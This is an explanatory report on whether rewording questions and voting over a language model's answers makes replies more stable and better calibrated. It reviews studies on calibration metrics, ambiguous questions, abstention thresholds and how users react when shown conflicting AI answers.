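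*Brittlebench*, a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model less sensitive to changes in a question's text. It applied 15 kinds of change, including typing errors, extra punctuation and rewordings, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.0 points for GPT-5, which the researchers ran with minimal reasoning.

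The reasoning test used Claude Opus 4.5 and three kinds of damage to the text: typing errors, missing common words and extra spaces.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Clean questions | Damaged questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
| With reasoning | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

Reasoning reduced the drop by only 0.4 points. The damage also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as graded by GPT-5, which may explain why reasoning didn't help more.

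According to the study, adding worked examples to the prompt raises accuracy but often makes models more sensitive. But in its averages over all the changes, the drop was smaller with examples for four of the six open models and larger for two.

Neither strategy involved voting, and the reasoning test didn't include rewordings, so *Brittlebench* doesn't show whether combining answers would make them more stable across users. It does show that reasoning helps only a little with damaged text.

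### Rewriting every question into one standard form

Software can address differences in users' wording directly by first rewriting every question in a standard form. Both Redpath questions might become "What was Anne Redpath's place of death?" If the standard questions are identical and the replies are deterministic, both users get the same answer. Suppose the rewriter produces the same standard question for 90% of pairs, and single answers match 52% of the time for the rest. Then about 95% of all pairs match (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.52), with only two calls per user.

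If the model gets the standard wording wrong, though, every user gets the same wrong answer. Having a model rewrite the question might help in some cases. In *Brittlebench*, rewording slightly raised the accuracy of four of the six open models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o, which did the rewording, may have made the questions more standard and so easier to answer. But GPT-5 lost 5 points on the same kind of rewordings, so a standard form would need testing with each model.

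The main danger is merging questions that look alike but have different meanings. Raj and colleagues mention two questions about *The Simpsons*: when it first aired as a short on *The Tracey Ullman Show* (19 April 1987) and when it first aired as a half-hour show (17 December 1989). If a rewriter reduces both to "When did *The Simpsons* first air?", the answers will match, but at least one user will get the wrong date.

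The opposite problem arises when a question is vague and the rewriter has to guess what the user wants. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) has the rewriter report whether it added information, list its assumptions about the user's goals, and rate how plausible each one is. If an important assumption seems doubtful, software could then keep the user's wording or ask for clarification.

A system can also put the question into a standard form and then generate the rewordings from that form, so that it takes a vote over the same set of rewordings for everyone who asks for the same fact. This prevents voting from causing two users to get different answers.

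## Does the share of agreeing answers show how likely the combined answer is to be right?

A higher vote share usually means the combined answer is more likely to be right, but the share is a poor estimate of that probability. On hard questions, answers that win 80% or more of the votes can be wrong almost half the time.

### What a vote share estimates

The simplest confidence score is the vote share. It estimates how often the model gives the combined answer across wordings, not how likely that answer is to be true.

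Small numbers of votes cause further errors. An answer that the model gives to 80% of wordings will get all five votes 33% of the time, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to every wording. Using only the leading answer's share also inflates the estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. If a model picks at random among three answers, one of them right, the leading answer gets 56% of five votes on average but is right only a third of the time.

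### Three measures of a confidence score

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, using five rewordings of each:

| Vote share | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 40% | 10 | 2 | 20% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence and weighted by group size. Every gap here is 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points.

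The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 if the vote was unanimous and 0.36 if the share was 60%. The system scores 0.23. A perfect score is 0, and a constant confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether right answers get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet is won, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, and this system's is 73%.

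*CALIBER* (2026) notes that confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the system reported its overall accuracy, 62%, for every answer, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 50%. If it instead subtracted 20 points from every vote share, its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would stay at 73%. A developer who has questions with known answers can therefore often correct poor calibration afterwards, but no correction that keeps the scores in the same order can improve AUROC. This makes AUROC the better test of whether rewordings add information.

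### Ten rewordings and three small models

Kamoda and colleagues had found that combining answers could improve calibration even when it lowered accuracy. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested vote shares directly on three sets of multiple-choice science questions, using Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Each model wrote ten rewordings of each question without seeing the options, then answered them with deterministic decoding. The most common answer became the prediction, and its vote share served as the confidence estimate.

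These are the results for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, with four styles of rewording:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, confidence always 100% | 74.2% | 25.8 points | 0.517 | 50.0% |
| One answer, model's own probability | 74.2% | 25.2 points | 0.503 | 74.1% |
| Synonyms | 61.9% | 12.0 points | 0.512 | 84.6% |
| Changed sentence structure | 55.5% | 12.5 points | 0.571 | 81.7% |
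| Free paraphrase | 52.5% | 10.2 points | 0.592 | 82.7% |
| Added detail | 60.2% | 13.3 points | 0.509 | 84.7% |

The Brier scores here add up the errors over all the options, so they run from 0 to 2.

Yang and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the first row, which is a very weak baseline because a system that always reports 100% has an AUROC of 50% by definition and an ECE equal to its error rate. The model's own probabilities are a fairer comparison. The best style of rewording beat these probabilities on AUROC in all nine combinations of model and test, but on the Brier score in only two. The Brier score is probably the better overall measure here because it also reflects the lost accuracy.

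Some of the gain in AUROC may also be artificial. A rewording that spoils a question creates new errors, and these are easy to detect if they scatter the votes. Yang and colleagues suggest that their rewordings may have completely destroyed the meaning of some questions. One original question asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. The version with added detail mentions "enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options that contain the word "enzymes".

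A system could avoid the loss of accuracy by returning the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to estimate confidence in it. The confidence would be the share of rewordings whose answers agree with that answer. Yang and colleagues instead scored the answer that won the vote.

They also tested self-consistency with the original wording. It beat the best style of deterministic rewording on the Brier score in five of the nine combinations, so the case for rewording over repeated sampling was weak even in these early models.

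### Can the votes recover hidden probabilities?

Yang and colleagues argue that rewording can reveal the probabilities a commercial model hides. Suppose that only two answers, A and B, are in contention. The model's last layer computes a score d, which is positive when it favors A, and converts it to a probability:

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Deterministic decoding reveals only whether d is above zero. Rewording the question shifts d by u, and the model answers A if d + u is above zero. If u follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with mean 0 and scale 1 across rewordings, the share of rewordings that produce A equals the hidden probability, 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

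The vote share depends heavily on the scale. If the hidden probability is 80%, a scale of 1 gives a vote share of 80%, but a scale of 0.5 gives 94% and a scale of 2 gives 67%. A rewriter won't necessarily produce a scale of 1. Near-copies would tend to shift d very little and make the model look more confident than it is, while drastic rewordings would tend to shift d a lot and make it look less confident than it is.

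Yang and colleagues checked the distribution for Mistral-7B with added detail and found it close to logistic. However, if the votes had recovered the hidden probabilities, they should have had about the same calibration error as the model's own probabilities. The error was 13.3 points for the votes and 25.2 for the model's own probabilities. More likely, rewording made an overconfident model less confident, which Yang and colleagues also predict when the shifts are larger. Exact recovery would be undesirable for this model because it would reproduce the 25-point error.

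### The same number of samples, spread over more wordings

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, ran a cleaner comparison on open factual questions by fixing the number of sampled answers and varying how many wordings those answers came from. They used the first 1,000 questions from each of two sets and repeated each test five times. The table shows GPT-3.5's AUROC.

| Samples | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
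|---|---|---|
| 12 from one wording | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| 6 from each of two wordings | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 from each of three wordings | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| 3 from each of four wordings | 87.4% | 71.1% |
| 2 from each of six wordings | 86.4% | 72.0% |
| 1 from each of six wordings | 84.9% | 69.6% |

The share of agreeing answers separated right combined answers from wrong ones slightly better with six answers, one to each of six wordings, than with twelve answers to one wording. This comparison doesn't count the work of writing the rewordings. Results typically varied by about a point between runs, so the difference between four and six wordings could be due to chance.

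Accuracy hardly changed when Cox and colleagues varied the wording. Sampling more randomly from one wording also raised AUROC, but it lowered accuracy.

Their score measured how widely the answers' embeddings were spread, not the share of answers that agreed. Semantic entropy is closer to a vote share. It groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are divided among the groups. With 12 samples on TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 80.1% with one wording to 83.1% with four. Cox and colleagues describe these results as better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, so the results don't show that answers with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

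### Uncertainty from wording and from sampling

Cox and colleagues also split the spread of answers into variance between wordings and variance within each wording.

Suppose a model answers two wordings of the Redpath question four times each. If it always answers Edinburgh to one wording and London to the other, all the variance comes from the wording. If it answers Edinburgh twice and London twice to each wording, all the variance comes from sampling.

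Cox and colleagues used this split to compare two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The base model was trained only to continue text, while the chat model was trained further using human feedback. With six samples from each of two wordings, they expected chance alone to make the wording part 16.7% of the total.

| Llama 2 on TriviaQA | Part due to wording | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
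|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.0% | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Chat | 38.0% | 79.2% | 83.6% |

Rewording helped the chat model much more than the base model. Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that base models generalise well from wording to meaning and that later training makes models more sensitive to wording. But the base model's 34.0% was also about twice the level expected by chance, so wording affected it too. One pair of small, old models is little evidence about chat training in general.

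Splitting the disagreement into a sampling part and a wording part also doesn't show how much of it comes from a lack of knowledge. A model that never learned a painter's birth year may guess a different year each time it answers the same wording. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates uncertainty due to the prompt, the model's knowledge and the sampling procedure, but describes the three as overlapping. For example, an ambiguous question can make sampled answers more varied.

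In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) object that measuring disagreement across reworded prompts "conflates prompt noise with model uncertainty". They make this point in passing and don't test it. The objection is fair if a low vote share is taken to mean that the model hasn't learned a fact, because one bad rewording can lower the share even for a fact it has learned well. It matters less if the aim is only to predict errors, since mixing the two kinds of uncertainty helped predict GPT-3.5's errors. Sun and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the model's probabilities for a single prompt. This avoids noise from rewordings, but it can't show whether another wording would change the answer.

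### Results from newer models

The advantage Cox and colleagues found didn't reappear in a larger test of newer models. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several confidence scores on 16 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. These are the averages on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA:

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
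|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 77.8 points | 49.0% |
| Agreement across rewordings | 41.1 points | 77.3% |
| Agreement across samples of one wording | 39.3 points | 79.2% |
| Stability when a neutral sentence is added | 16.6 points | 82.3% |

Agreement across rewordings was much more informative than the model's stated confidence, which did no better than chance. But rewording was slightly worse than repeated sampling on both measures, as it was on all five other benchmarks. On one of them, a test of high-school statistics, rewording had the lower AUROC for 14 of the 16 models.

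Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to rewordings that shift the question's meaning, citing earlier studies, and partly to models that repeat the same wrong answer. Newer models may also be less sensitive to wording, so that rewordings add more noise than information. The differences were only about 1 to 3.5 points of AUROC, and more careful rewording might reverse them. Still, this is the broadest evidence from newer models, and it doesn't support generating rewordings just to obtain a confidence score.

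Wu and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which keeps the question's wording and puts a sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, a remark that artists can release an EP in any year of their career comes before "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" The score measures how much the distribution of answers changes. This avoids the risk of rewording the question badly, although the added sentence could still contain a hint.

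Its large advantage in ECE is weak evidence that it is better at identifying the right answers. Most models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so a method that gives lower scores will usually have a lower ECE there. The gain in AUROC over repeated sampling was 3.1 points. The method also collected 60 answers per question, 30 with added sentences and 30 without.

### High agreement on wrong answers

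*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that high agreement overstated GPT-4.1's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Fifty-three people on a graduate course wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question they were assigned. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. If vote shares were calibrated, it would have been wrong in fewer than 20%.

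The error rate among high-agreement answers varied between models. In the same comparison, GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, although it was slightly more accurate overall than GPT-4.1. Its rate was 28% in a separate group using prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A smaller check, with ten samples for each of 48 questions, found rates of 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The same vote share can therefore correspond to quite different error rates in different models, and a correction worked out for one model may be badly wrong for its successor.

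Changing the prompt didn't always stop the answers from agreeing on a wrong one. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it, usually two or three people with different prompts. Ding notes that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. The prompts also changed only the instructions around the question, so rewording the question itself might have exposed some of these errors.

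Changing the order of the options revealed instability that repeated sampling had not shown. Ding asked 48 of the questions in their original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35%. On multiple-choice tests, a vote share is therefore likely to be more informative when it includes several option orders.

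### Agreement that disappears when context is added

A model that gives the same right answer every time can still change it after seeing others give a wrong one. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed the model a made-up conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible but wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

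All 30 answers came from one wording, so the test doesn't show whether agreement across rewordings would have been a better guide. False testimony is also a much stronger influence than a change of wording, and a person might reasonably reconsider after hearing several others disagree. The size of the drop also depended on the setup, since in another of the paper's experiments the same model was still 62 to 81% accurate when all the other agents were wrong. But the result matters for systems that add search results or earlier messages to the prompt, because a vote share measured on the question alone may not apply once that material is added.

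Xu and colleagues found that a model's answers to related questions helped predict which facts it would still get right when given misleading context. They ranked the facts by how often the model correctly answered both the main question and about eight related ones. With misleading context, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%.

A chatbot can't calculate this score for a new question, because the calculation requires the right answers. But in some cases it could check whether the model's answers contradict each other. For example, the model was asked which city in Waldo County, Maine, was the starting point of a certain railroad. It always answered Belfast, which is right, but when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. Software could run that check without an answer key, because the county is part of the question.

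## Does combining the answers hide the instability from users?

Combining answers hides a model's instability if the software shows only the winning answer and discards the votes. Asking the question only once also hides the instability, and leaves no votes to inspect. A developer can keep the votes and use them to tell users when the answers disagreed, although experiments with users suggest that showing every conflicting answer isn't always the best way to do this.

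### Two very different votes

Suppose a system asks two questions in nine wordings each, with these invented results:

| Question | Votes | Reply to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Anne Redpath die? | Edinburgh 9 | Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh. |
| When was Emmy Noether born? | 1882: 4, 1883: 3, 1881: 2 | Emmy Noether was born in 1882. |

Both replies are correct and sound equally certain, but most wordings of the Noether question produced a different year from the one in the reply. The user can't see this, so they have no more reason to check the date than the place.

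Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem to show how much information the votes can contain. If each vote is right with probability p and the winning answer leads by d votes, the chance that the winner is right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

For nine votes that are each right 70% of the time, this gives:

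| Split | How often it occurs | Chance that the winner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 4.0% | 99.95% |
| 8 to 1 | 15.6% | 99.7% |
| 7 to 2 | 27.1% | 98.6% |
| 6 to 3 | 28.8% | 92.7% |
| 5 to 4 | 24.5% | 70.0% |

A user who sees only the combined answer can know only that such answers are right about 90% of the time on average. If the votes were shown too, the user could see that about a quarter of the answers are no more reliable than a single call. Real votes are less informative than this, because a model often repeats the same mistake across wordings.

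Voting may also make developers less likely to fix the underlying problem. If users once got three different birth years for Noether and now mostly get the same one, they will probably complain less, even though the model is no better at recalling the date. This is a plausible guess about incentives, not an experimental result.

### Benchmark scores obtained by voting

A benchmark score obtained by voting overstates the performance customers will get if their software calls the model only once. In Bahuguna's test of repeated sampling, the gap was 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 points for Llama-3-8B.

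The differences on individual questions were much larger. On a few, voting raised the chance of a right answer by as much as 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Where the gains were that large, a single call was right at most 34% of the time for Qwen and 30% for Llama, yet a voted score could count those questions as solved. On other questions, voting lowered the chance of a right answer by up to 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, so the voted score understates how often a single call is right. A laboratory that publishes a voted score should also publish the single-call score and the number of votes.

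Reporting both scores still wouldn't show how often answers change, because answers that become correct can offset answers that become wrong, as Faghih and colleagues found on factual questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* recommends that evaluations of pathology models also report how many answers change under rewording. In its tests, up to 25% of answers changed when both the question and the framing around it varied.

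### What a single call hides

The strength of the case against voting depends on what voting replaces, since a single answer can also hide the instability. In the Noether example, a user who types one of the nine wordings at random has a 44% chance of reading 1882, a 33% chance of reading 1883 and a 22% chance of reading 1881. Each reply would look as certain as the combined answer, and neither the user nor the developer would discover the conflict unless someone asked again in different words.

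Combining the answers also produces the evidence of this conflict, and the software can easily keep it because nine short answers take up almost no storage. Sasahara and colleagues treat how to merge the votes and what to show users as separate design choices. They recommend recording the votes before merging them, and evaluating how often the votes split as well as how often the majority is right.

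*Jagged Judges* (2026) provides some evidence that such a record is useful. It had nine AI models judge the same items and tested ways to predict which items would get unstable verdicts. The best predictor was the size of the majority among the nine models, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. The figure was 0.42 for whether a model repeated its own verdict and 0.37 for whether the verdict survived a change in the order of the arguments. However, the best predictor used nine different models, and reordering the arguments, which is closer to a format variant, was the weakest of the three.

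A record of split votes also gives developers a list of questions to investigate, which partly reduces the worry about incentives if someone reads the record.

Discarding the vote counts can still be slightly worse than asking the model once. If a product advertises that it checks every question in nine ways, users may reasonably take its answer as confirmed. They would then trust an answer that won a 4–3–2 vote more than a single unchecked reply.

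### Questions with more than one right answer

The British television series *The Office* ended in 2003, and the American version ended in 2013. Suppose a user asks "When did *The Office* end?", and nine faithful rewordings produce five answers of 2013 and four of 2003, so the majority vote returns 2013. A user who meant the British series gets the wrong date, although each of the nine answers is correct for one of the two series. More rewordings won't help, because the question is ambiguous.

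Votes can split because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unsure of a fact, such as a date, and the two cases look the same from the votes alone. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to tell them apart. A language model writes clarifications of the question, such as "This refers to the American version," instead of rewording it. The model being tested then answers the question several times with each clarification.

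They measure disagreement with entropy, which is 0 bits when all the answers match and 1 bit when they split evenly between two. The total entropy has two parts:

total = part due to ambiguity + average entropy after clarification

Suppose the two versions of *The Office* are equally likely to be the one the user meant. Two models could then give these results:

| | Model that knows both dates | Model that knows neither |
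|---|---|---|
| Answers for the American version | Always 2013 | Half 2013, half 2003 |
| Answers for the British version | Always 2003 | Half 2013, half 2003 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average after clarification | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Part due to ambiguity | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, which contains both ambiguous and clear questions. Their ambiguity score separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for the entropy of answers to the original question. Using the dataset's correct clarifications raised the score's AUROC to 89.8%, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in finding the possible meanings.

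Nahum, Nayman and colleagues argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) that a model's answers can mislead about whether a question is ambiguous, even after the question is clarified. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest tip or the highest occupied floor, but the question can look clear because both meanings may have the same answer. A model may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

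Their method groups the clarifications by meaning without asking the model for any answers. Across three benchmarks, it used 4 to 26 times fewer tokens and raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 60.9% to 63.3%, which is still not much better than chance.

Showing the votes won't always reveal that a question is ambiguous either. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models can interpret an ambiguous question in only one way and answer consistently, so all nine wordings might produce the answer 2013. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, notes that methods measuring only total uncertainty become much less reliable when a question is ambiguous.

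Hou and colleagues suggest showing the user several clarifications to choose from. They tested this without users, by checking whether the answers to the clarifications included the one a user might want. Adding clarifications made this more likely, but the gain was smaller on AmbigQA, where the ambiguities are often subtle, than on instructions they had made ambiguous on purpose.

Asking the user to clarify makes sense for "Who is the president of this country?", which has too many possible answers to list. For *The Office*, it is probably easier to give both dates and say which series each belongs to. If one meaning is much more likely, the system can assume that meaning and say so in its answer. Most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably mean the American one, but a Canadian user would benefit from seeing "on the US bill" in the reply.

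### Declining to answer when the votes split

A system can also decline to answer when too few of the votes agree. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* that strict voting thresholds can make the remaining answers much more trustworthy, with a relatively modest drop in coverage, the share of questions the system still answers.

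Take the invented system from the previous section, which asked 100 questions in five wordings each and got 62 right. Raising the minimum vote share has these effects:

| Minimum vote share | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| 60% | 90% | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| 80% | 70% | 52 | 18 | 74% |
| 100% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer cancels out the benefit of one right answer, the 80% threshold is best, with a net benefit of 34. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, only the 100% threshold has a positive net benefit (40 − 3 × 10 = 10).

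The strictest rule looks best if you read only the last column, because that column leaves out the 22 right answers that the system withholds. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticises evaluations that report only accuracy on answered questions, and compares methods at the same coverage instead.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a vote among four different models. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the panel was right 73.4% of the time when it answered everything. When it answered only if all four models agreed, its accuracy rose to 92.5%, but it answered only 53.4% of the problems. For every 100 problems, it gave about 23 fewer wrong answers but also 24 fewer right ones. Requiring three of the four to agree gave 88.8% accuracy at 71.8% coverage.

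Agreement was a less reliable sign of a correct answer on two other tests. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, because the models shared some errors. One model's answers to several wordings will probably share even more errors.

Declining to answer can also hide instability. If the reply to the Noether question is just "I don't know", the user doesn't learn that every answer fell between 1881 and 1883. A reply such as "My answers conflicted: 1882, 1883 and 1881" would be more useful because it would help the user check the date elsewhere.

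### How people react to conflicting answers

Showing people conflicting answers makes them less willing to follow an AI, whether it is right or wrong. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three AI-generated passages, and answered again. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, and others named Germany.

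The table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. When three passages conflicted, "the AI's answer" means the answer that two of them gave. The no-conflict column includes people who read only one passage.

| First answer and AI's answer | No conflict | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
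| Participant right, AI wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Conflict reduced switching by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. In this comparison, it made people more cautious without helping them tell good advice from bad. The groups are small, and everyone answered the same question, so the percentages are rough.

Lee and colleagues also measured how well people understood the passages. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. After adjusting for factors such as the share of correct passages, conflict raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations and lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability by 0.16. The benefit for understanding appeared with two passages but not with three. Some people who read three followed the majority, as a plurality vote would. One explained that Germany had come up two out of three times.

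*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect when a single reply contradicted itself. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One reply contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent.

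Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, which the researchers hadn't added deliberately, so some of the difference may come from the questions. None of the correct answers came with a contradiction, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject more correct answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that the consistency of an AI's explanations affected several measures of people's reliance on it but not their accuracy.

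Links to sources worked better in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2%. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. The links mostly led to accurate pages, which a deployed system can't guarantee.

Agreement between answers can also make people trust them too much. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one or more AIs on predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time. Small panels improved people's accuracy compared with a single AI, but larger panels didn't improve it further. People relied too much on panels whose members strongly agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure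 to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

These results suggest that a short list of the different answers with their vote shares would work better than nine separate replies. But no participants in these experiments saw one model's answers to different wordings of the same question, so this design still needs testing.

Another option is to show the votes only when a user asks for them. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested optional second opinions with 336 people who judged the sentiment of texts with an AI's help. Those who asked for second opinions followed less of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often.

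People may also need to know how much disagreement is normal. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, if 20 independent votes are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least two votes go against the majority in about 61% of cases. A user who sees those votes might wrongly conclude the answer is doubtful.

Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three displays: the individual answers, the answers with the vote margin and an estimated confidence, and a single answer with access to all the votes. They would keep a minority answer visible whenever it points to a serious risk. For example, if seven of nine wordings lead the model to answer that two medicines are safe together and the other two lead it to warn of a dangerous interaction, the user should see the warning.
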